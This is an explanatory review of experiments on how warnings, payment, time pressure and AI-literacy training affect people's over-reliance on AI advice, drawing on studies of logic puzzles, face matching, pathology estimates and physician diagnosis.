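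The warning more clearly raised confidence. People who had read it rated their own decisions at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for those given basic instructions. An employer who judged such a warning by asking staff to rate their own decisions would probably conclude that it had worked.

### Being responsible and having to answer to someone

The responsibility notice did not significantly increase checking or correct choices, as recorded by the software. However, people who had read it agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, at 3.50 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for those with basic instructions.

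Kupfer and colleagues define responsibility as the duty to complete a task and distinguish it from accountability. A notice can give someone that duty without changing what happens if they neglect it, so it does little to raise *L*, the checker's stake in finding an error. A checker has more to lose by opening no applications if they expect their manager to ask which ones they opened.

The notice did include some accountability, because participants were told to expect questions about their reasoning. The researchers never asked these questions, but participants learned this only at the end, so it can't explain why they didn't check more. More likely, the prospect of being questioned didn't worry them much, because they knew they were in an experiment and a poor explanation would probably have had no consequences for them.

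Kupfer and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that, in earlier research, people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided, but not when they were responsible for the result. This explanation doesn't fit very well, since participants were told in the notice that they would be asked about their reasoning. The second is that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so the other groups may have felt responsible too. That is plausible, but students in the flight simulators made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable. The Graz result is therefore better evidence against relying on a notice than against making people answer for their decisions.

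### Paying people to be right

Payment changes *L* more directly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers deliberately chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

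Participants in the first two experiments received no payment for accuracy. Those without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants, chosen at random, gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

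| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fifth experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the results were similar. The third experiment also measured confidence. Without payment, people who could consult the AI were right much less often than people who could not, yet they rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for the other group.

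Payment helped a little. In the fourth experiment, it reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. In all three experiments that offered payment, it raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI by five to seven percentage points, but they still did much worse than people without the AI.

Under this payment rule, declining a question loses nothing, so answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% sure of being right. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with the AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong. Over six questions, that works out to an average loss of about 36 cents, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without the AI.

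Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. The researchers tried some newer models, which often answered most of the questions correctly, so people used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice. If so, their mistake was to estimate *p* far too low, which a warning or a practice failure could correct. None of the five experiments included either, and the researchers list AI literacy as a question for future work.

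They also did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so the results show how payment affected whether people asked for advice, followed it or declined to answer, but not whether it made them check. The payments were small, although the $0.60 at stake was more than the basic fee of £0.30. Larger sums, or the risk of looking foolish in front of colleagues, might have had more effect.

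### Months of correct answers, and a deadline

The Berlin sessions lasted hours, whereas people normally gain experience with a machine over months or years, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. Students who had met an early failure kept checking for the full two hours of the longer sessions. But two of them later followed a false diagnosis after 20 correct ones, while none did so after five. This is consistent with the lesson slowly wearing off, but two people are far too few to establish that, and students without an early failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Office staff might go for weeks without noticing a mistake by a good language model. Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating warnings regularly and suggest planting deliberate errors in the system, but they tested neither.

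It is also uncertain whether trained people would keep checking under a deadline. The Berlin students had a running clock and two other tasks, but their checks took seconds, far less time than looking up a reference or reading a contract. With the most automated version of the aid, they took an average of 21 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order, including any checking. They still checked less thoroughly when it took more effort, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened.

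The ten-minute limit in Graz may not have put many people under pressure, since the recorded times add up to an average of about seven minutes per task. Kupfer and colleagues note that real recruiters work under more stress and with more applications. Neither study compared trained or warned participants who had different amounts of time, so the results can't show how much of the extra checking people would still do under a shorter limit.

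## Time limits: logic puzzles, luggage X-rays and tumour samples

Several research groups have given people different amounts of time for the same task with the same AI. Their experiments show how much more often hurried people follow wrong advice and, separately, whether their work gets worse as a result.

### Medicines for aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to play doctors treating aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and a set of rules. In one puzzle, an alien with brain fog also counted as having low blood pressure, and an alien with low blood pressure, a migraine, thirst and bloating could take tranquillisers. Participants used the rules to choose one medicine from a list. Two medicines would work. The one that treated more of the symptoms scored 1, the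 other scored 0.5, and any other choice scored 0.

The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It named the intermediate symptom behind its recommendation, such as low blood pressure, which participants could verify using the rules. One group saw the advice before answering. Another answered first and could change their answers after seeing the advice. A third had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of these arrangements.

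The time limit was fairly lenient because nobody had to stop when it ran out. The suggested time was 60 seconds per alien. The timer turned orange with ten seconds left, then turned red and counted into negative numbers. People who answered before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds to reconsider. A second clock counted down the time left in the whole session.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timers throughout or without them. Over-reliance here means the share of the AI's second-best and wrong recommendations that participants also chose.

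| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

When the advice came first, the timer raised over-reliance from 0.41 to 0.59, a statistically significant increase. Both groups used an AI with the same error rate, and there is no reason to think the hurried group started with a higher opinion of it. So people can accept more wrong answers without becoming less sceptical.

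Over-reliance rose less under the timer when people answered before seeing the advice, from 0.36 to 0.44. With the timer running, this group also over-relied significantly less than the group that saw the advice first. There is still only thin evidence that answering first protects people from the effects of haste. The two increases differ by ten percentage points, with a standard error of about 8.5 points, calculated from the printed standard errors, so the timer may have had the same effect on both groups.

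Accuracy barely fell in either group. The AI's advice was flawed in 40% of the puzzles, so an 18-percentage-point rise in over-reliance means people followed about seven more flawed recommendations per 100 puzzles. Half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point, and hurried people who ignored them would have made mistakes of their own. Without the AI, the timer cut accuracy from 0.66 to 0.51. People who saw the advice first and worked under the timer scored 0.74, better than unhurried people without the AI and slightly better than the AI alone.

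They also got through much more work. At the average speeds in the table, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without the timer and score 12 points. With the timer, the same person would treat about 29 and score 22, but would also follow about seven flawed recommendations instead of two or three. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong medicine does compared with leaving a patient untreated.

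### Haste that outlasted the timer

In the first experiment, the timer had no significant effect on over-reliance. The 159 participants did four five-minute shifts, alternating between working with and without the timer. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 0.51 in the untimed shifts and 0.56 in the timed ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who began with an untimed shift, then did a timed one, worked faster in their next untimed shift than in their first. The researchers suggest that these people had learned to do the task quickly and kept doing so, even if it made them less accurate. Some of the extra speed may just have come from practice, since this was their third shift.

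If hurried habits do persist, they are a problem for training, because staff might check carefully on a course with no deadline, speed up once back at their desks, and then stay fast in quiet weeks too. The experiment offers a little more evidence for this. Over-reliance in the first shift predicted over-reliance in the other three among people who began with a timed shift, but not among those who began without a timer. The second group had only 41 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real relationship, but it would be risky to judge how staff check under a deadline from a test without one.

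In the second experiment, the half of participants who over-relied least on the AI did better than both the AI alone and people working without it, even under time pressure. This is partly circular, because people who follow fewer flawed recommendations will tend to score better. However, most of the pattern remained when the researchers grouped people by how much they over-relied in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify these people in advance.

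The people who over-relied most seemed to benefit from having to answer before seeing the advice. In the group with mixed arrangements, under the timer, they got 55% of hard puzzles right when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only took them longer. These comparisons were exploratory and involved a fraction of the participants, so they are more a suggestion for designers than an established result.

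### Machines that beat a hurried person

Following a machine more often can improve the result. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more. Their overall performance improved if the aid was highly reliable and suffered if it was not.

People with plenty of time can be too sceptical. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), an earlier study by Rice and Keller found that unhurried operators tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried operators tended to follow the aid, and did as well as it would have alone or better. The 2013 follow-up found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. This makes sense, because someone who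 can find the target anyway has less to gain from the aid.

Manzey's group in Berlin got less encouraging results with luggage X-rays. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image, and worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment the aid's advice came before the inspection, and the shorter time worsened performance with or without the aid. In another it came afterwards, and the shorter time worsened performance only for people working alone. The shorter time never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid by itself.

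The luggage results favour giving advice second, whereas in the alien puzzles people were about as accurate either way and much faster with the advice first. One difference is that the inspection time for each X-ray was fixed, so participants saved no time by following the aid at once. Which part of the task is short of time also matters. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao's group in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Shortening the first look had no consistent effect on how much people relied on the AI, but shortening the time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less, perhaps because they had too little time to give up their first answer.

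In these experiments, people had to judge for themselves how reliable the machine was. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) instead told participants, truthfully, that a simulated facial-recognition system was right 92.3% of the time. The 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and had to decide whether both photos showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, they gave their answer, saw the system's answer and could change their own.

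People did not supervise the system well even though they knew its exact error rate. Their first answers were 65.3% correct and their final answers 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by accepting every verdict. They rejected many correct verdicts and often abandoned their own correct answers when the system was wrong. They would have learned nothing new from a course on exactly how sceptical to be, because they already knew the error rate but could not tell from it which verdicts were wrong.

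Less viewing time did make people change their answers more often, on 17.7% of trials after 2 seconds compared with 14.8% after 10. This was partly because their first answers were worse and so disagreed with the system more often. On the trials where the system erred, the advice cut accuracy by 44% after 2 seconds, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10. These drops did not differ significantly, but each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants had unlimited time to answer but could not look at the faces again, so they could check the system's verdict only against their memory, unlike a passport officer, who still has the traveller at the desk.

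Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that accurate AI offset some of the harm from time pressure, while faulty AI lowered accuracy whether or not people were under time pressure. People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its answers. That is some evidence that scepticism helps, but trust may not have been the cause, because people who scored lower on fluid intelligence or enjoyed thinking less also adopted its answers more often.

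### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants had no professional experience of the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had worked in the field for over 15 years. They estimated what percentage of the cells in images of tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when a sample contains too little tumour.

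Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing.

In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI was also wrong. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone gave a right estimate when the AI was also right. Time pressure did not make the changes from right to wrong more frequent, since 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without. But those wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more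 common.

The evidence for greater severity is weak. With only 19 cases on each side and widely varying errors, the gap of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be chance. The AI also may not have caused all 38 mistakes. Some experts would probably have changed their minds about borderline samples anyway, and they did not repeat the task without the AI after two weeks to check this. The 7% is a share of all consultations, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the over-reliance rates in the alien puzzles.

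The researchers also measured how far the AI moved each estimate. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)**

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 52%. The estimate has moved 12 points out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 12/20 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is negative if the estimate moves away from the advice and above 1 if it overshoots. If the advice matches the initial estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

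Rosbach and colleagues kept every value between 0 and 1 by dividing the size of the change in the estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. In the example, this is 12/(12 + 8), again 0.6. But this version counts any change as reliance, even one away from the advice. If the pathologist went from 40% down to 30%, away from the AI's 60%, the ordinary weight would be −0.5, whereas the adjusted weight would be 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25. Estimates made two weeks apart will often differ for no particular reason, which probably inflates the measure.

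By this measure, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. In a regression, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Not all of this increase should be treated as bias, because people should put more weight on advice when their own estimates get worse. The experts' average error when working alone rose from 13.6 points without the countdown to 15.3 with it. If two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is *h*² / (*h*² + *a*²), where *h* is the typical size of the human's error and *a* that of the AI's. If the AI is as accurate as an unhurried expert, the best weight is 0.50 without the countdown and about 0.56 with it. This increase of 0.06 matches the one Rosbach and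 colleagues observed.

The experts also did better with the AI overall. Their average error with the AI and a countdown was 12.2 points, compared with 13.6 when they worked alone without a countdown. However, they moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though not as far as when it was better. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but the researchers warn that they may also ignore good advice.

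### A clearer display and a failure in practice

Designers might hope to solve this by showing more of the reasoning behind a recommendation, so that people can assess it quickly. Tatasciore and Loft tested this idea in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission.

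People with 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. A more transparent display made people more accurate, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit, probably because the extra information takes time to read. In the formula for when a check is worth doing, extra information can raise *d*, the chance of catching an error, without lowering *c*, the minutes the check takes.

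Another possible remedy is to let people see the machine fail before they start, as in Manzey's training experiments. Haduong and Smith (2024) tried a very small version of this in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They first practised on two reviews, one of which the AI got wrong, and learned afterwards whether their own decisions had been correct. In the main task the AI was wrong about half of the reviews, but participants did not know this.

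Each participant judged some reviews with a bonus paid only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Accuracy was significantly lower on these reviews. Participants who saw an explanation with the AI's verdict were less likely to take correct advice and less likely to resist wrong advice, although time pressure by itself did not significantly predict either tendency. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". One practice failure was evidently not enough for this person, but the experiment can't show whether the practice helped, because every participant had the same practice.

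Participants averaged 20 seconds on the timed reviews and 30 seconds on the others, so most could have worked at their normal pace and still met the limit. A visible clock can make people hurry more than they need to, which suggests that an employer could benefit from removing it, even without extending the deadline.

By contrast, when participants stood to lose $0.80 for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but they were hardly any more accurate. Previous research had put human accuracy on these reviews at about 55%, close to guessing, and more effort does little good when people can't tell right answers from wrong ones however long they look.

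### Essays and software

Office work with a language model usually involves more than accepting or rejecting a single answer. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a more realistic task. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

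Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
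|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot in the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start scored highest when they had 10 minutes and lowest when they had 30. The overall reversal was statistically significant, but many of the individual comparisons were not. At 10 minutes, people with early access scored significantly higher than those with late access, but not significantly higher than those with no chatbot. At 30 minutes, no two of the four essay scores differed significantly.

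The clearest harm was to what people learned from the documents. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout remembered the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people who had no chatbot. They also judged the documents' trustworthiness correctly only 34% of the time, compared with 44%. Both differences were significant. The extra time gave people without a chatbot a chance to read, but people who had one from the start made little use of that time.

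Zhi and colleagues never saw the chatbot misrepresent a document in their own tests, so their experiment did not test whether people catch AI errors. It does show how relying on the chatbot early could make errors harder to catch later, because someone who has not read the sources has little to compare a summary with. With 30 minutes, people who wrote first and consulted the chatbot at the end produced less one-sided essays than people without it. With 10 minutes, the chatbot came too late to be much use, and 38% of those with late access said they could not use it effectively.

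Professional programmers also hand more of their work to AI when they have less time. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens and keystrokes of 40 freelance developers as they built small web applications. The developers had either one hour or four, and could use any AI tools they liked.

The researchers divided each recording into steps and used a language model to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. If a developer took 12 steps with AI and would have needed 20 without it, the offloading score is (20 − 12)/20 = 0.4. Developers with one hour had a significantly higher average score (0.451) than those with four (0.308). The two groups rated their mental workload almost identically, at 3.63 and 3.56, so a manager who asked them how hard they were working would probably not have noticed the difference in offloading.

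Developers with higher scores generally understood their finished software less well. A few offloaded a lot but still understood it, and they had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. The score is therefore not a measure of over-reliance, and the researchers did not count how many wrong outputs the developers accepted. Similarly, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that planners in a missile-planning simulation used the automation more often under time pressure but showed no significant change in how they solved the problem.

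### When it is reasonable to rely on a machine in a hurry

Following the machine is reasonable when it is more accurate than anything a person could manage in the time available. For a question with two possible answers, a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the chance that the machine is right and *h* the chance that the person is, and suppose that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the machine is the one that is right is

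**r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]**

In the face-matching experiment, *r* was 0.923 and *h* was about 0.65, so the system would be right in about 86% of disagreements. Participants who said they were "definitely" sure of their first answer were right 74% of the time, but the system would still be right in about 81% of their disagreements with it. In the hotel-review experiment, *r* was 0.5 and *h* was about 0.55, so people would be right slightly more often if they kept their own answer. The errors in these studies were probably not fully independent, since some faces are hard for everyone, but the difference between the two experiments is large enough that it would remain.

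The calculation comes out very differently when a person can consult good evidence. Suppose that 90% of an AI's references are genuine, and that someone who looks each one up in the journal judges it correctly 99% of the time. When that person concludes that a reference is false, there is only about an 8% chance that it is genuine. In most of these experiments, people who didn't follow the machine had to rely on their own quick, fallible judgement, whereas in much office work they can open a source that settles the matter. Accepting the output in a hurry is then a failure of the work as a whole, even if it is sensible for an employee with ten other things due that day.

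Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. In pathology, overestimating the share of tumour cells is generally more dangerous than underestimating it, because the sample may then be sent for a genetic test that gives a false negative. Hurried experts may be more accurate on average with an AI and still need to slow down for samples near the threshold for testing. Hospitals and other employers can decide in advance which cases deserve extra time, instead of leaving staff to decide under time pressure.

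None of these experiments gave people proper training in scepticism before varying the time. Hua and colleagues told participants the system's true accuracy, and Haduong and Smith showed them one failure. Swaroop and colleagues did roughly the opposite of the Berlin training by making the AI's first two recommendations correct, because early errors can put people off it. The results therefore show that people without such training rely on machines more when hurried, and can do so without trusting them more. To find out whether training still works under a deadline, researchers would have to train half of the participants and then give half of each group less time. The benefit of experiencing a failure in Manzey's experiment was so large that the training could still be worthwhile even if time pressure halved it.

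## Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and his colleagues tested 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The team ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which later appeared in the journal NEJM AI.

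The result matters to hospitals. As AI tools take over more drafting and diagnosis, the clinician "becomes the final filter", according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality. The agency warns that this depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### Six cases in 75 minutes

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional medical resources and, if they wished, read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to get sound recommendations and the other half to get recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that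 trained doctors should be able to identify them.

For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Reviewers scored each part without knowing which group the doctor was in. The scoring plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave the top diagnosis only two points, so a doctor could get it wrong and still score fairly well. The researchers therefore also reported results for the top diagnosis separately.

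| | Sound advice | Three of six flawed | Simple difference | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group averaged about 62% on the flawed cases, on both measures. Individual scores varied much more in that group, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7, so the errors probably lowered scores a lot in some cases and little in others.

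About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the flawed advice affected only the doctors who read it, they got the top diagnosis right only about half the time on the flawed cases. This estimate is rough because the doctors who consulted ChatGPT may have differed in skill from those who didn't.

The AI in the trial was wrong in half of the cases, which is much worse than any AI a hospital would knowingly use. The adjusted loss of 14 points across six cases amounts to 28 points per flawed case. If only one recommendation in 20 were flawed and each flawed one did the same harm, the average loss would be 1.4 points. But doctors who have just read 19 good recommendations may check the twentieth less closely, so each error could do more harm in practice than in the trial.

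### No untrained doctors to compare with

Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to flawed advice. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's review of recent research, says the investigators found that AI literacy training "made no difference in automation bias", but they could not have found this without an untrained group.

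The researchers did not vary the time limit either, and it may not have been very tight. In an earlier trial by the same team, also with 75 minutes for up to six cases, doctors averaged about ten minutes per case, or an hour for six. The doctors in the later trial had far longer than the pathologists who got ten seconds per image, so extreme haste probably doesn't explain their errors. The trial provides little evidence about what the same doctors would do in a crowded clinic, where they would probably have less time to look anything up.

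That earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a more favourable picture of trained doctors, but the model's advice contained no planted errors. All 58 doctors who completed the trial had received AI training beforehand. Those who could use the model alongside conventional resources scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points.

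Doctors in an earlier American trial, who had not taken such a course, gained much less from using a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of their 50 participants access to one. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The course may not explain the larger gain in the Pakistani trial, because the Americans already scored 74% without help, which left less room for improvement, and the two trials also differed in country and time limit. Testing whether the course made the difference would require a trial that randomly gave it to some doctors.

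The model working alone beat the Pakistani doctors who used it by 11.5 points, so some of them either rejected good advice or asked the model less useful questions. A course that only made them more distrustful could have widened that gap. Yet doctors outperformed the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, and Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. He also warned that doctors who rely on AI may accept flawed outputs without questioning them, and LUMS calls training in critical evaluation essential. His results support teaching doctors what a model tends to overlook more than teaching them general suspicion.

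### Students who could not tell good influence from bad

A lecture is a more common form of training than a 20-hour course. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students an introductory lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI. In a diagnostic exercise afterwards, the students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

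Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. The students who had done worst on their own gained the most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the chatbot had affected their answers, but apparently could not tell whether it had improved them.

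Like Qazi's trial, this study provides only limited evidence about training, because every student heard the lecture. It does suggest that knowing AI can be wrong is not enough for someone who lacks the medical knowledge to recognise a particular error. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding case practice and a teacher-led discussion, which might help more because students would learn which changes were mistakes.

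Qualified doctors can have the same difficulty. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. About 13% of them detected none. The clinicians as a group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, higher stakes raise *L*, the loss avoided by finding an error. This can persuade a doctor to spend longer on a check, but does little if *d*, the chance of recognising the error, stays low. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy from the US Federation of State Medical Boards, which states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The policy gives doctors a reason to check but doesn't make them better at recognising errors.

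Ashoo also points out that opening a cited study is the easy part. The doctor must then decide whether the model interpreted the study correctly and whether the combined evidence supports its conclusion for this patient. Training can make doctors better at these steps, but they take even a skilled doctor a lot of time. A doctor who does all of them repeats much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

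### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

Wrong information may harm diagnostic reasoning whatever its source, so the lower scores in the first trial are not necessarily a sign of automation bias. A doctor who reads a persuasive but mistaken note from a specialist may also misdiagnose the patient.

The trial's design can't rule this out, because both groups had access to advice from ChatGPT and only its correctness differed. To find out whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine, the researchers would have needed to show other doctors the same flawed text and attribute it to a colleague or a textbook. If those doctors had made fewer errors, the difference would have been due to trust in the machine.

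The final scores also don't show how doctors reached their answers. Some may have accepted ChatGPT's diagnosis without consulting anything else, which would be automation bias. Others may have studied the case carefully and found the flawed argument convincing, which is a separate mistake and needs a different remedy.

On the three flawed cases, one group received wrong advice and the other received right advice, so the difference between their scores combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. The 28-point loss per flawed case is almost the same as the 27.5 points that trained doctors gained from the model in the earlier trial. Doctors with flawed advice may therefore have done about as well as they would have with no advice. This is only a possibility, because the cases were different and overall scores were much higher in the later trial. A group without AI would have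 tested it.

Other studies suggest that bad advice is worse than no advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations made students significantly less accurate than a group given no AI explanations, while correct explanations did not significantly help.

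Experienced doctors also abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer. The study had no human adviser either, so it can't show whether the same advice from a colleague would have misled them too.

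A wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient if a colleague's note could have caused the same mistake, but the reason doctors accept wrong suggestions affects which remedy a hospital should choose. A course on the limits of AI addresses the cause if doctors defer to ChatGPT because they overrate machines, but only part of the problem if any plausible suggestion can mislead them. The second explanation would weaken the case for relying on AI training.

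### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tried changing what doctors saw when they opened the advice. They tested 72 AI-trained doctors, again with six written cases and errors planted in three of the recommendations. The advice came from ChatGPT-5.1, and doctors could choose whether to consult it.

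Half of the doctors saw two additional cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to remind them that it could be wrong. The second, specific to each case, was a numerical rating and a traffic light that showed how confident a group of language models was in the recommendation.

According to the registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the colour depends on the average of three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

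If ChatGPT's test accuracy is 80%, ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% give a red light because they average 70%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% average 90%, which gives an orange light. The light is green only if all three models are completely confident, and even then the designers kept a standard safety warning on the screen.

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on cases with sound advice, they raised scores by about 15 points on each case with flawed advice. The 7.6-point gain is a little over half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered scores in the first trial, although the model had changed and the confidence interval ranges from a small benefit to nearly complete recovery.

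Since both groups had AI training, the trial shows that a change to the interface can help people who have already taken a course. It doesn't show that the cues would work without the course, because training may have helped the doctors understand what a red light meant and what to do about it.

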